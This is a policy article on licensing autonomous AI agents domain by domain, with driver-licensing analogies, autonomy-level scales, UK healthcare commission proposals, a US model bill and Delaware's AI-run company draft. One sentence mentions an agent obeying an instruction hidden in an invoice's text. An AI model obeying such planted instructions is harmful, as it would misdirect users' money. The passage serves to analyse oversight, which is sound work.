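# Licensing autonomous AI one domain at a time

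## What a staged, domain-by-domain licence is

A staged, domain-by-domain licence is a proposed way to regulate AI systems that act without a person approving each step. A regulator would first let a system act in one narrow domain, usually under close supervision, and would later widen, narrow or withdraw the permission as evidence came in. A system's domain is the set of tasks, users, places and conditions in which it may act. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or correcting each step. The proposal mostly concerns AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as sending messages, changing records or moving money.

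In law, a licence permits an act that would otherwise be unlawful, so it can exist only where there is a prohibition. What the permission is called matters much less. In the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a licence to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and statutory exemptions, so an agency that calls its scheme a pilot may well be licensing.

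As an invented example, suppose the law forbids AI agents to make payments from company accounts without a licence, and a software firm with several hundred customers applies for a licence for an agent that pays invoices. At the first stage, the agent may prepare payments to suppliers that the customer has dealt with for at least a year, but a clerk must release each payment. At the second stage, the agent may pay these suppliers up to £500 an invoice without the clerk's approval, and the clerk handles anything larger. At the third stage, the agent may pay any supplier on the customer's books, with the same £500 limit.

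### The parts of the licence

To write this down, the regulator has to decide six things. The first is who holds the licence. It could be the firm that makes the agent, which knows what changed in the last update, or the company that uses it, which knows which suppliers are real. In the example, the maker holds it. The second is the domain (established suppliers, one bank account, ordinary invoices). The third is the degree of autonomy (whether a clerk releases every payment or only those over £500).

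The regulator must also say what evidence an agent needs for promotion to the next stage. It might require 20,000 payments prepared under supervision, with clerks correcting no more than an agreed share, and an outside audit of a sample. The triggers for demotion must be just as definite. They might include a payment to a fraudster's account, an error rate above a ceiling, a failure to report an incident, or the replacement of the AI model inside the agent. Without definite triggers, the regulator will have to argue each case with the maker while the agent keeps making payments.

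The remaining issue is liability. At the first stage a clerk releases each payment, so if the agent pays the wrong party, there is somebody to ask about it. At the second stage no clerk sees the payment, so the licence has to settle in advance whether the maker or the customer bears the loss. The regulator may also want proof that whoever bears it can pay.

### Learner drivers and design limits

The idea has two sources, both from road transport. The first is graduated driver licensing, which moves new drivers to full driving in steps. *Graduated Driver Licensing*, a page from the CDC, the US public-health agency, lists three: supervised learning, then independent driving with restrictions in high-risk conditions, then full privileges. Teenagers are the main concern because, per mile driven, drivers aged 16 to 19 are three times as likely as older drivers to be in a fatal crash. According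 to AAMVA, the association of North American licensing officials, the early restrictions make up for a driver's inexperience, and drivers reach the next stage by building a substantial record of safe driving under controlled conditions. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says young drivers must show responsible behaviour at each stage before they advance.

The other source is the operational design domain, or ODD, which restricts a machine. It is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features such as lane markings. One of the standard's examples is a truck that collects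 parts from a fenced-off seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a prescribed route and only in daylight. All the conditions must hold at once, so driving the prescribed route at night is outside the truck's ODD.

An ODD is a description with no legal force of its own. The manufacturer defines it, generally to match what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that revenue and risk management may also influence it. It becomes binding only when a regulator writes it into a permit, as some have done for automated vehicles.

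Both analogies are limited because they rely on general human competence. A driving test samples a few manoeuvres on a few roads, and the examiner trusts that the driver can handle the rest. A seventeen-year-old who has never driven past a school fair still knows what children are and that they run. SAE International also relies on this competence, in a way, when it defines full automation as the ability to drive anywhere that a typically skilled human reasonably could. Nobody can assume the same competence in a machine. An agent that has matched 20,000 invoices correctly may still obey an instruction that somebody has hidden in the text of the next one, whereas a clerk would find the instruction odd and ignore it.

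Restrictions on learner drivers and on software also lift for different reasons. A learner improves by driving, so months behind the wheel provide both training and evidence of skill. Software that stays fixed does not improve with use, so months of operation provide only evidence of how good it already was. An update may well improve it, but the earlier record then describes a somewhat different system.

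A licence for an AI system covers every copy of it, whereas a driver's licence covers one person, who can be in only one car at a time. If several hundred companies run the invoice agent, a single flaw can misdirect money from several hundred accounts in an afternoon, and a single demotion can stop every copy. The scale also helps the regulator, because those companies may produce more payments to study in a week than one clerk makes in years.

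### Width of domain and degree of autonomy

SAE International calls what a system does without its user and the conditions in which it does so orthogonal, but acknowledges that its numbered levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation, combine them into one scale for simplicity. This can mislead, because a higher level doesn't always mean a harder job. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4, with nobody standing by to take over, for decades, because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 car, which may call on a person to take the wheel, has a much harder job if it drives in mixed traffic and bad weather. To describe a driving feature properly, an engineer has to give both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), a pair that SAE International calls a usage specification.

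A staged licence is in effect a list of such pairs. Moving from the first stage to the second gives the invoice agent more autonomy with the same suppliers, and moving to the third adds suppliers without changing its autonomy. The regulator can also allow different levels of autonomy in different domains at the same time. It could let the agent pay old suppliers unaided while a clerk still releases every payment to a new one, much as one car may offer supervised driving on the motorway and unsupervised valet parking. Autonomy and domain overlap somewhat, since the £500 limit could count as a bound on autonomy or on the domain of unsupervised payments, but this makes little practical difference so long as the licence fixes both.

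Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw a similar distinction for agents of all kinds. They rate autonomy from 0 to 5 and, separately, generality, meaning the range of roles and tasks that an agent can handle. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3 for both when it has tools. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast is hard to dispute, because the car needs less supervision and can do far fewer kinds of task. Generality is not quite the same as domain, because it describes what a system can do rather than what it is licensed to do. A general-purpose system, one that can do many kinds of task including some its maker never planned for, may be licensed only for invoices, and engineers and inspectors then have to keep it within that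 limit.

For the autonomy axis, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The invoice agent at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk works through the pile, and the agent drafts a payment for the clerk to release |
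| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time | The clerk takes disputed invoices and the agent takes routine ones, in a shared queue |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes | The agent runs the monthly payments and asks the clerk whom to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | The agent pays up to £500 alone and asks for a signature above that |
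| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only shut it down |

Although "approver" is the user's role at level 4, the first stage of the example, in which a clerk approves every payment, belongs near level 1, where the agent carries out nothing until the user agrees to it. The agent reaches level 4 in the second stage. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so a regulator who wants a human being to release the payments has to say so.

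They also worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve. A level describes the role designers expect the user to play, and what the user does can differ greatly from it. SAE International openly accepts this for cars, where a person who falls asleep while on standby in a Level 3 car still counts as the standby driver. That is reasonable in a vocabulary for engineers, but it would be a serious gap in a licence. The regulator of the invoice agent would want to know how many invoices the clerk actually opened.

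### What a system can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat these levels of autonomy as design decisions, not measures of skill. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a working scheme on this distinction for the oil company ExxonMobil. It uses one five-step scale for what a system can do and another for what it may do. Reviewers choose a permitted level no higher than the system's capability level, after asking how much damage a mistake would cause, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be responsible for it.

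ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level of autonomy below what they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run the whole job from a stated goal, but a person supervises it because a careless repair can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. These cases show how a company sets such levels, but not whether the caution prevented any accidents.

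Because of this separation, as Zheng and colleagues point out, an organisation can raise or lower what it permits without reassessing the system's abilities. A regulator that demotes the invoice agent after a fraud therefore need not show that the software got worse; the fraudsters may have become more skilled. An excellent score on a bookkeeping test would raise the ceiling but would not by itself entitle the agent to pay anyone.

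### Neighbouring kinds of permission

ExxonMobil's levels are permission settings that its own managers choose and can change without asking a regulator. Many customers of the invoice agent would set similar limits anyway, some stricter than the licence. The licence sets the outer limit, which the customer cannot lift.

A domain licence also differs from product approval, which applies to a design and comes before sale. Once a regulator has approved a medicine for one illness, doctors in many countries may prescribe it for another. A domain licence governs how the system is used, so if the invoice agent starts to negotiate loans, it has left its domain even though its software hasn't changed.

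A licence to train or release a model applies earlier, to the developer of the general-purpose model inside the agent, when nobody can list all the model's future uses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have a very different profile with other tools and in another environment. That is a good reason to license the assembled agent, but the model still matters, and a country could require both licences. Some proposals would instead license the person who uses an advanced system, which is closer to an ordinary driving licence than anything discussed here.

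The closest arrangement to a staged licence is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator temporarily relaxes named rules for a supervised trial. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, notes that no definition of a sandbox is universally accepted. Under the EU AI Act's definition, reproduced in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), an authority lets providers develop, train and test an innovative system according to an agreed plan, "for a limited time under regulatory supervision", and in real-world conditions where appropriate. A sandbox could well serve as the first stage of a licence. But its rules may leave open what happens to the system after the trial ends, whereas a staged licence has to set out in advance what the holder must show to advance and what will return the system to an earlier stage.

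### Three positions

Supporters of staged licences think an AI system should earn autonomy one domain at a time, because a narrow, supervised start produces evidence while mistakes are still small enough to correct. Advocates of permission by default think people should be free to deploy such systems unless there is good evidence of harm, and that a licence would mainly protect firms that are already established or that get licensed first. A third group thinks domain licences permit too much, because a general-purpose system may not stay within the one task it was approved for, and a series of narrow approvals could add up to a degree of autonomy that no regulator has judged as a whole.

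## The case for permitting autonomy one domain at a time

Much of the recent official support for staged licences comes from healthcare, where regulators already decide which products may reach patients. In September 2025 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Two practising NHS doctors led it, and it published its recommendations on 10 September 2026.

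### L-plates for medical AI

The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars. A new model would start work "under close supervision and tight guardrails", and the MHRA would authorise it more fully only once it had proved safe and effective in real use. The Commission expects this to bring promising models to patients sooner. That makes sense if the alternative is a single decision, because a regulator with doubts about a model could only refuse it or wait for more evidence.

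The first stage would restrict both where and how a model works. HTN, a British health-technology news site, reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that manufacturers could work with hospitals and other providers that demonstrate enough "AI readiness". They would add risk controls and gather evidence towards full authorisation. The manufacturer and the provider would agree by contract which controls each had to maintain, so that the whole burden did not fall on frontline staff.

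The Commission had discussed readiness at a meeting in March, and the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) define it as having the digital infrastructure, governance and skills to use AI systems safely. Under a staged licence, this makes the hospital part of the domain, so the same software could be lawful in one hospital and unlawful in another. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, gives the reason, which is that a hospital has to know whether its own staff are using a model safely for the purpose at hand, as well as whether the model itself is safe.

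Commissioners disagreed in March about whether such a scheme was desirable or feasible, but agreed that somebody would first have to define readiness and which AI systems counted as novel. They wanted manufacturers to remain fully responsible for showing that their products were safe, and suggested a fast way to settle disputes so that long court cases would not interrupt early access. At the time, the chair described the proposals as material for discussion, not as plans under development.

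By October the government had accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). But its commitment to staged authorisation is fairly weak. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government will "explore" such pathways, and that a roadmap for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. The first staged authorisation is therefore some way off.

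The proposal also concerns new medical AI in general, much of which only advises a clinician. It is good evidence that a regulator's advisers favour starting narrowly and moving to later stages based on results, but weaker evidence that they want those later stages to remove the clinician.

### Other ways to earn permission

Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, says agents that perform clinical functions must have evidence behind them and must keep performing well. Its framework, released in October 2026, has four questions covering the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who answers for its actions. This kind of authority is granted for particular tasks, so an agent could earn the right to renew prescriptions, as one does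 in a pilot in Utah, and still have no authority to diagnose anyone. The AMA cannot license software, and it has an interest in setting a high bar because its members do the work these agents would take over, though that interest doesn't make the bar wrong.

Abu Dhabi's Department of Health, which has regulatory power, released a framework in 2026 for AI systems that perform clinical tasks directly. *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (Yesil, 2026) describes formal routes to authorisation for autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, which must have physician oversight and refer complex or unusual cases to a doctor immediately. Patients do not arrive sorted into those a system with a narrow domain may treat and those it may not, and referral solves this problem. But it depends on the system recognising unusual cases, and a system that mistakes a rare illness for a common one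 will probably not refer the patient.

Feng and colleagues, who name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role, propose a more general autonomy certificate. A third party would issue it to state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and environment. To find that level, evaluators could measure how much help the agent needs from a user to reach a required test score. The invoice agent might get a certificate for level 4 with established suppliers and level 1 with new ones. The certificate relies on testing, whereas the Commission's stages rely more on a record of real use. A regulator could sensibly ask for a certificate before the first stage and a record before the second.

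The phrase "AI driver's licence" can also mean a licence for people. Under that proposal, anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would have to study the risks and pass a test, and providers would have to check for the licence. This could reduce misuse and careless use. It would do much less to address the risks of autonomy, because a clerk's licence is no evidence of how the invoice agent will act when the clerk isn't supervising it.

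### Limited loss

The simplest argument for starting small is that a faulty system then does less damage before anyone finds the fault. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that causes harm in 1% of the cases it handles. If a regulator permits it to handle 1,000,000 cases at once, the expected number of harms is 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 2,000. Permitting only 1,000 cases at first reduces the expected number in that stage to 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2.

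The first stage would also almost certainly reveal the fault. If the fault exists, the chance that 1,000 cases pass without a single harm is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that somebody notices the harm and that one harm is enough for the regulator to stop the system. If supervisors recognise only one harm in five, the chance of missing the fault rises to about 14%, and the expected total number of harms, including those after promotion, rises from about 2 to about 272. Most of the benefit remains, but the quality of supervision matters a lot.

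The argument fails for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, a stage of 1,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, so the system will almost always advance to the next stage with the fault intact.

| Hidden fault (20% likely to exist) | Expected harms if permitted in 1,000,000 cases at once | Expected harms with a first stage of 1,000 cases | Chance that the stage reveals the fault, if it exists |
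|---|---|---|---|
| Harms 1 case in 100; supervisors notice every harm | 2,000 | 2.1 | Over 99.99% |
| Harms 1 case in 100; supervisors notice one harm in five | 2,000 | 272 | 86% |
| Harms 1 case in 100,000; supervisors notice every harm | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |

Missing the rare fault matters when rare failures are catastrophic. If all harms are equally bad, it hardly matters, because the fault is expected to cause only 2 harms in a million cases. If each of those harms were 1,000 times as bad, the rare fault would do as much damage as the common one, and the first stage would prevent only about 1% of that damage. Adding stages helps somewhat. With successive stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cases, the chance of finding the rare fault before full release is about 67%. Statistical confidence bounds determine how long a clean record must be to rule out such a fault.

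Waiting also does harm. Suppose the million cases are a year's worth, and that a sound system would prevent one harm in every 1,000 cases compared with present practice. There is an 80% chance that the system is sound. If the first stage lasts a year, it avoids about 2,000 expected harms, but the people who go without the system suffer about 800 that it would have prevented. If a sound system would prevent more than about one harm in 400 cases, the year's wait does more harm than good. If the stage lasts only a month, the expected harm from waiting drops from 800 to about 66. Supporters of staging therefore have good reason to want short stages.

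Another problem with the figure of 2,000 is that it applies only if nobody stops the full release. At a million cases a year, a system handles about 19,000 in its first week. If doctors noticed the common fault and withdrew the system at the end of that week, about 38 harms would be expected. The first stage would then prevent about 36 harms, fewer than the 66 that result from waiting a month.

The argument that staged licensing limits losses is strong where harm is frequent but slow to appear, or where it reaches every user at once. If a scan misses a cancer, for example, the error may go unnoticed for months. But slow harms also lengthen the first stage, because a missed cancer comes to light only as the patient's illness progresses. Where harms appear quickly and withdrawal is easy, staged licensing may prevent little loss.

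### Learning from use

Supporters also argue that some facts about an AI system emerge only when people use it. According to HTN, the Commission thinks regulators designed their current methods for products that change little and can be assessed at a single point in time. AI products may change quickly, and they perform differently depending on the data, staff and routines around them. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, concludes that regulators cannot rely on a single approval "and assume the job is done". Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but he also sees more of these systems in use than most people do.

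None of this by itself requires stages. The Commission recommends monitoring AI medical devices continuously throughout their working lives, and the MHRA could in principle do this for devices it had fully approved on the first day. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market. But a manufacturer that already has full permission gains little by looking for its own product's failures. A staged licence adds a motive, because the manufacturer has to produce the evidence before its permission is extended.

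Updates can make that evidence out of date. In March, commissioners considered a partial remedy, a plan in which the manufacturer specifies changes to a device in advance and how it will control them and assess their effects. They wanted to tie such plans to monitoring, so that evidence would accumulate as the system's abilities changed. The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of 2026.

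A system's record under supervision can also make it look better than it is. ai@cam warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for a decision that the AI has in practice already made. If doctors accept nearly everything a system proposes, its low rate of corrections could mean that it is accurate or that the doctors have stopped checking, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A regulator can find out by having other doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. This is expensive, but much easier with 1,000 cases than with a million.

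### Reversibility

A small permission is easier to take back. If a regulator withdraws a system from three hospitals after two months, the staff who did the work before are probably still there and still know how to do it. If the system has been in every hospital for five years, some of the staff who used to do the work will have left and others will be out of practice, so withdrawing it could harm patients. The regulator would then have a good reason to tolerate a system it would never have approved at the start.

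This argument also supports permitting systems earlier. A regulator that can easily demote a system can permit it with less proof than one that expects its decision to be permanent. But the regulator must be able to enforce a demotion. The Commission recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. Its members' worry about long court cases also applies to demotion, because a manufacturer could use litigation to keep a permission that the regulator wants to withdraw.

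Demoting a system withdraws its permission, but it does not cure a patient who has taken the wrong drug, and it may not recover money that the invoice agent has sent to a thief. The best first domains are therefore those in which people can also correct individual mistakes. A system that drafts appointment letters is a better candidate than one that sets insulin doses, even if both are right equally often.

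### Public consent

Staged permission may also be the only kind that the public will accept. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the two doctors who chaired the Commission write that trust "must be earned". They say people disputed only how healthcare should use AI, not whether it should. Over a year, the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and developers. It found broad public support, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when and how AI is used in someone's care.

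The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, explored these views in more depth with 78 members of the public at workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The participants' top priority was accuracy. They also saw human oversight as a critical condition, wanted regulation in proportion to risk, and insisted that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

A supervised first stage fits these conditions well because it provides human oversight while accuracy is still in doubt and produces results that people can examine before they accept the next stage. The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. Patients could then judge for themselves whether a system should have advanced to the next stage.

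The engagement does not show that people would accept the last stage. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, says patients want to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians". Someone who holds that view could accept the L-plate but object to the full licence, however good the AI's record. Public consent therefore supports a gradual start more than eventual autonomy, and a regulator would have to ask the public again before each major step.

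It is also easy to read too much into dissatisfaction with the present rules, because the critics want different changes. HTN (2026) reports that 73% of respondents in the Commission's research disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, with 34% calling for "significant reform" and 35% for a "complete overhaul". One healthcare professional complained that the route into the NHS was too restrictive, while other respondents wanted more monitoring after approval. A staged licence could satisfy both groups, since it admits systems earlier and requires longer monitoring, but it could disappoint both if the first stage is slow and the supervision is poor.

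### What the case assumes

All four arguments depend on early failures resembling later ones. The Commission's first stage could easily violate this assumption, because it would favour the hospitals best prepared for AI. Those hospitals are likely to have better records and more staff to notice mistakes. A system that does well there may do worse in a hospital with old computers and too few nurses, and the first stage would provide little evidence of how it performs in such hospitals. Their patients would also wait longer for a system that works, which is hard to reconcile with the public's demand that no group get worse care.

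Some failures appear only at scale. For example, fraudsters have much more reason to study an invoice agent that makes a million payments than one that makes 1,000. Regulators can reduce the problem by adding different kinds of hospital or customer at each stage and by paying experts to attack the system. They cannot remove it, because other people's behavior also changes at the later stages.

The case also assumes that regulators will promote and demote systems when they should. Officials may face an inquiry if they promote a system too early and a patient dies, but they will rarely hear from the patients whom an earlier promotion would have helped, so sound systems may well wait years for promotion. Demotion also has opponents, including the manufacturer and the hospitals that have come to rely on the system. Both decisions require staff who can interpret the evidence. Jennifer Dixon, who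 runs the Health Foundation and sat on the Commission, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Yesil raises a similar doubt about Abu Dhabi, where regulators have yet to prove that they can evaluate complex, changing systems without stalling their use in hospitals.

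## The case for permission by default, and whether licensing protects incumbents

If regulators tend to promote sound systems too late, one remedy is to stop requiring permission. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case for permission by default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would allow a new technology unless the people who want to restrict it can show that it will do serious harm. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) applies the same rule to AI.

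Licensing and permission by default can lead to the same decision once the evidence about an AI agent is clear. Until then, licensing makes the developer wait, while permission exposes the public to possible harm. The evidence is unclear for most of a new agent's early period, so the choice of default decides many cases.

### What a licence can prevent

Thierer mainly argues that rules built around the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones, and that nobody sees the loss. Suppose developers can think of 100 new uses for an agent. Ten would each earn $1 million and the rest nothing, but nobody can tell in advance which are which, so each use is worth $100,000 on average. If a trial costs $20,000, developers will try all 100 and come out $8 million ahead. If a licence adds $100,000 to the cost of each trial, they will try none. Because they never apply for a licence, there are no refusals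 to show what was lost.

Licensing by domain makes this worse for general-purpose systems. A restaurant might use one agent to answer emails, take bookings, order vegetables, chase unpaid deposits and advertise for a cook. Those tasks could fall into five domains, with perhaps five regulators. The restaurant may also discover a sixth use that the maker didn't foresee and so couldn't have sought a licence for.

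In the United States, each state adds its own regulators. Lattof (2026), in *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*, counted 15 state bills on AI and health in 2023 and 168 in 2025. Many bills never become law, and not all of these would restrict anything, but a small firm still has to find out which ones apply to it.

### Liability and insurance instead

Advocates of permission by default would deal with harm through the law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection, which already covers every domain without anyone having to define the domain's boundaries. A maker who expects to pay for the damage will spend $60,000 to fix a fault in the invoice agent that would otherwise probably cost customers $100,000, even if no official knows the fault exists.

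*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Two of them favour liability for autonomous AI. A firm often knows more than a regulator about the risks of its own product, and courts spend effort only on cases where somebody claims to have been hurt, whereas a licensing office must also examine harmless products.

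Insurance adds a kind of private inspection. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes can charge more for a careless design or insist on an audit, though it cannot forbid the product. But insurers set prices from past losses, and new kinds of agent have no loss record. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, suggests that companies run by AI may be an entirely new challenge for that industry.

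It is also unclear who would pay. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, asks whether the user is always to blame when, for example, an AI sales agent defames a rival business. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the fault might lie with the customer that set it up, the firm that built it or the developer of the model inside it. Unless a licence assigns liability in advance, settling it may take years of lawsuits.

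Thierer's favourite precedent is the internet. The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* left the private sector to lead and warned governments against undue restrictions on online trade, and American firms went on to dominate the industry. This is a strong example of permission by default, but it didn't test liability well, because in 1996 Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Since the internet grew up with fairly little liability, its success is weak evidence that lawsuits would control agents that move money or treat patients.

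### A staged licence with the burden reversed

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from the Cicero Institute, combines permission by default with a staged licence. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the data company Palantir. The bill would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company that treats patients through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, the AI could diagnose patients and prescribe most drugs, but not controlled substances, without a person supervising each case. Version 2.0 is dated 17 August 2026. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same main terms, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac.

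The bill closely resembles what supporters of staging want. Every new company would start with a provisional licence for two years, unless it could clearly show sooner that it had met the standard. Meanwhile, the state could limit the AI to certain counties, illnesses or numbers of patients, and could require doctors to review a set number of cases before the AI worked alone. To grant a full licence, the official in charge would have to find that the AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same or a similar specialty. The company would report its results every year, and the state could suspend it if they got worse.

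The human standard is demanding because few AI products have had to match a clinician on real outcomes. But it is also loose, because an AI could equal a prudent doctor's overall error rate and still make mistakes that no doctor would make, or do worse for one group of patients. The bill allows the state to test an AI separately on different groups of patients but does not require it.

The reversal appears when the state is slow or unsure. Officials have 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If they miss the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once it swears under penalty of perjury that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts only 90 days, and the state can end it at any time by reaching a decision. But the limits on counties and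 patients are optional, and an official who has not finished with an application has probably not set any. An automatically licensed service could therefore start work with fewer limits than one that officials have fully examined.

Restricting AI providers as a class would be much harder. Any general rule that materially narrowed what they may do, or added a material barrier to entry, would need a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, or six votes. The governor would appoint the members and could dismiss them at will. Four would be licensed health professionals, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as health technology, ethics and patient safety. The professionals and the public member would have only five votes, so no restriction could pass without at least one expert's vote. The official in charge would also need substantial evidence of a risk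 to patients and would have to show that no milder rule could address it. Benchmarks fall under the same clause, so a strict new test for the full licence might also need six votes.

Under another clause, AI services covered by the bill are "presumed authorized unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". A new system has produced very little data, so this presumption favours the company when the system's risks are unknown.

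| Situation | Ordinary staged licence | AI Clinical Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator misses its deadline | The system stays out | The company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days |
| The regulator wants to restrict all such systems | It follows its usual procedure for making rules | It needs six of nine board votes and substantial evidence of a risk to patients |
| The evidence on a new system is thin | The maker has to produce more | The presumption favours the company, at least until it seeks a full licence |
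| The company wants a full licence | It must show a good enough record | It must show performance at least equal to a prudent human provider's |

The last row matters because the company would still have to prove something, but only after two years of treating patients. Version 2.0 also has a large exception to the limits that apply in the meantime. The company may exceed any state limit on location or patient numbers to treat a consenting patient whose doctor confirms one of several kinds of need, including living in an area short of health professionals, having several chronic conditions, or being unable to see a suitable clinician in time. These patients may have the most to gain from AI, but many are also hard to treat. A cap of 500 patients might mainly exclude healthy people who have a doctor nearby.

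The damages cap is the hardest part to reconcile with the theory. The bill limits what a company pays for non-economic harm, such as pain and disability, while the company is in the provisional stage and substantially follows the rules. Each state would set the amount. The cap does not apply to medical bills, lost wages, or cases of gross negligence or worse. Suppose a state chose $250,000, and an AI's mistake caused a retired patient $50,000 in medical bills and $750,000 in pain and disability. The patient would recover $300,000 of the $800,000.

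If liability is supposed to replace prior approval, it should be greatest while the AI is least proven. The bill instead caps liability in the provisional stage and lifts the cap with the full licence. Version 2.0 also sets a minimum length for the provisional stage but no maximum, so a company that could accept that stage's restrictions would have some reason to stay in it.

No state has enacted the bill. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, as Nonalgorithmic reports, and neither passed.

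### Delaware's companies without human managers

Delaware is considering a broader experiment. Its draft bill would let an AI agent be the legally recognised manager of a new kind of firm, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Some businesses already leave most decisions to AI. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff.

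Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for permission by default in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing the AIC, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They say that a ban on autonomous business would probably fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. If an AI-run business instead has a legal identity and its own capital, the people it harms can sue it.

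The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is close to Thierer's view of how to handle harm, but it would not grant permission by default. A committee would choose which firms could take part in a 30-month sandbox, normally within 30 days of each application, and silence would not count as approval. Each test would have to end within 24 months. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state laws and licences, but the agency responsible for a law could refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, and an AIC could not be a bank.

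John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the draft's liability shield is the incentive for businesses to take part. Each AIC would have a single owner, who would have to give it enough capital for its business and at least a minimum set by the Secretary of State. If the AIC had adequate capital when it caused harm, the owner would generally not be liable for what the AI did. The owner would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

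How well this protects the public depends on the amount of capital. Suppose an AIC has $100,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the owner's expected loss is only $1,000, because the owner can lose no more than the $100,000 in the company. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20,000 a year would save society far more than it cost, but the owner would lose money by buying it. The draft's wording leaves room for a court to find that $100,000 was inadequate for such a risky business and hold the owner liable. That would help the victims, but the owner would learn how much capital was enough only after the accident.

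Ordinary limited companies also shield their owners from liability, so supporters can fairly ask why an AIC should be treated differently. One reason is that an injured person can usually sue a human manager who personally committed the wrong, which gives the manager a reason to be careful. An AIC lacks this safeguard because its manager is software, with nothing to lose in a lawsuit.

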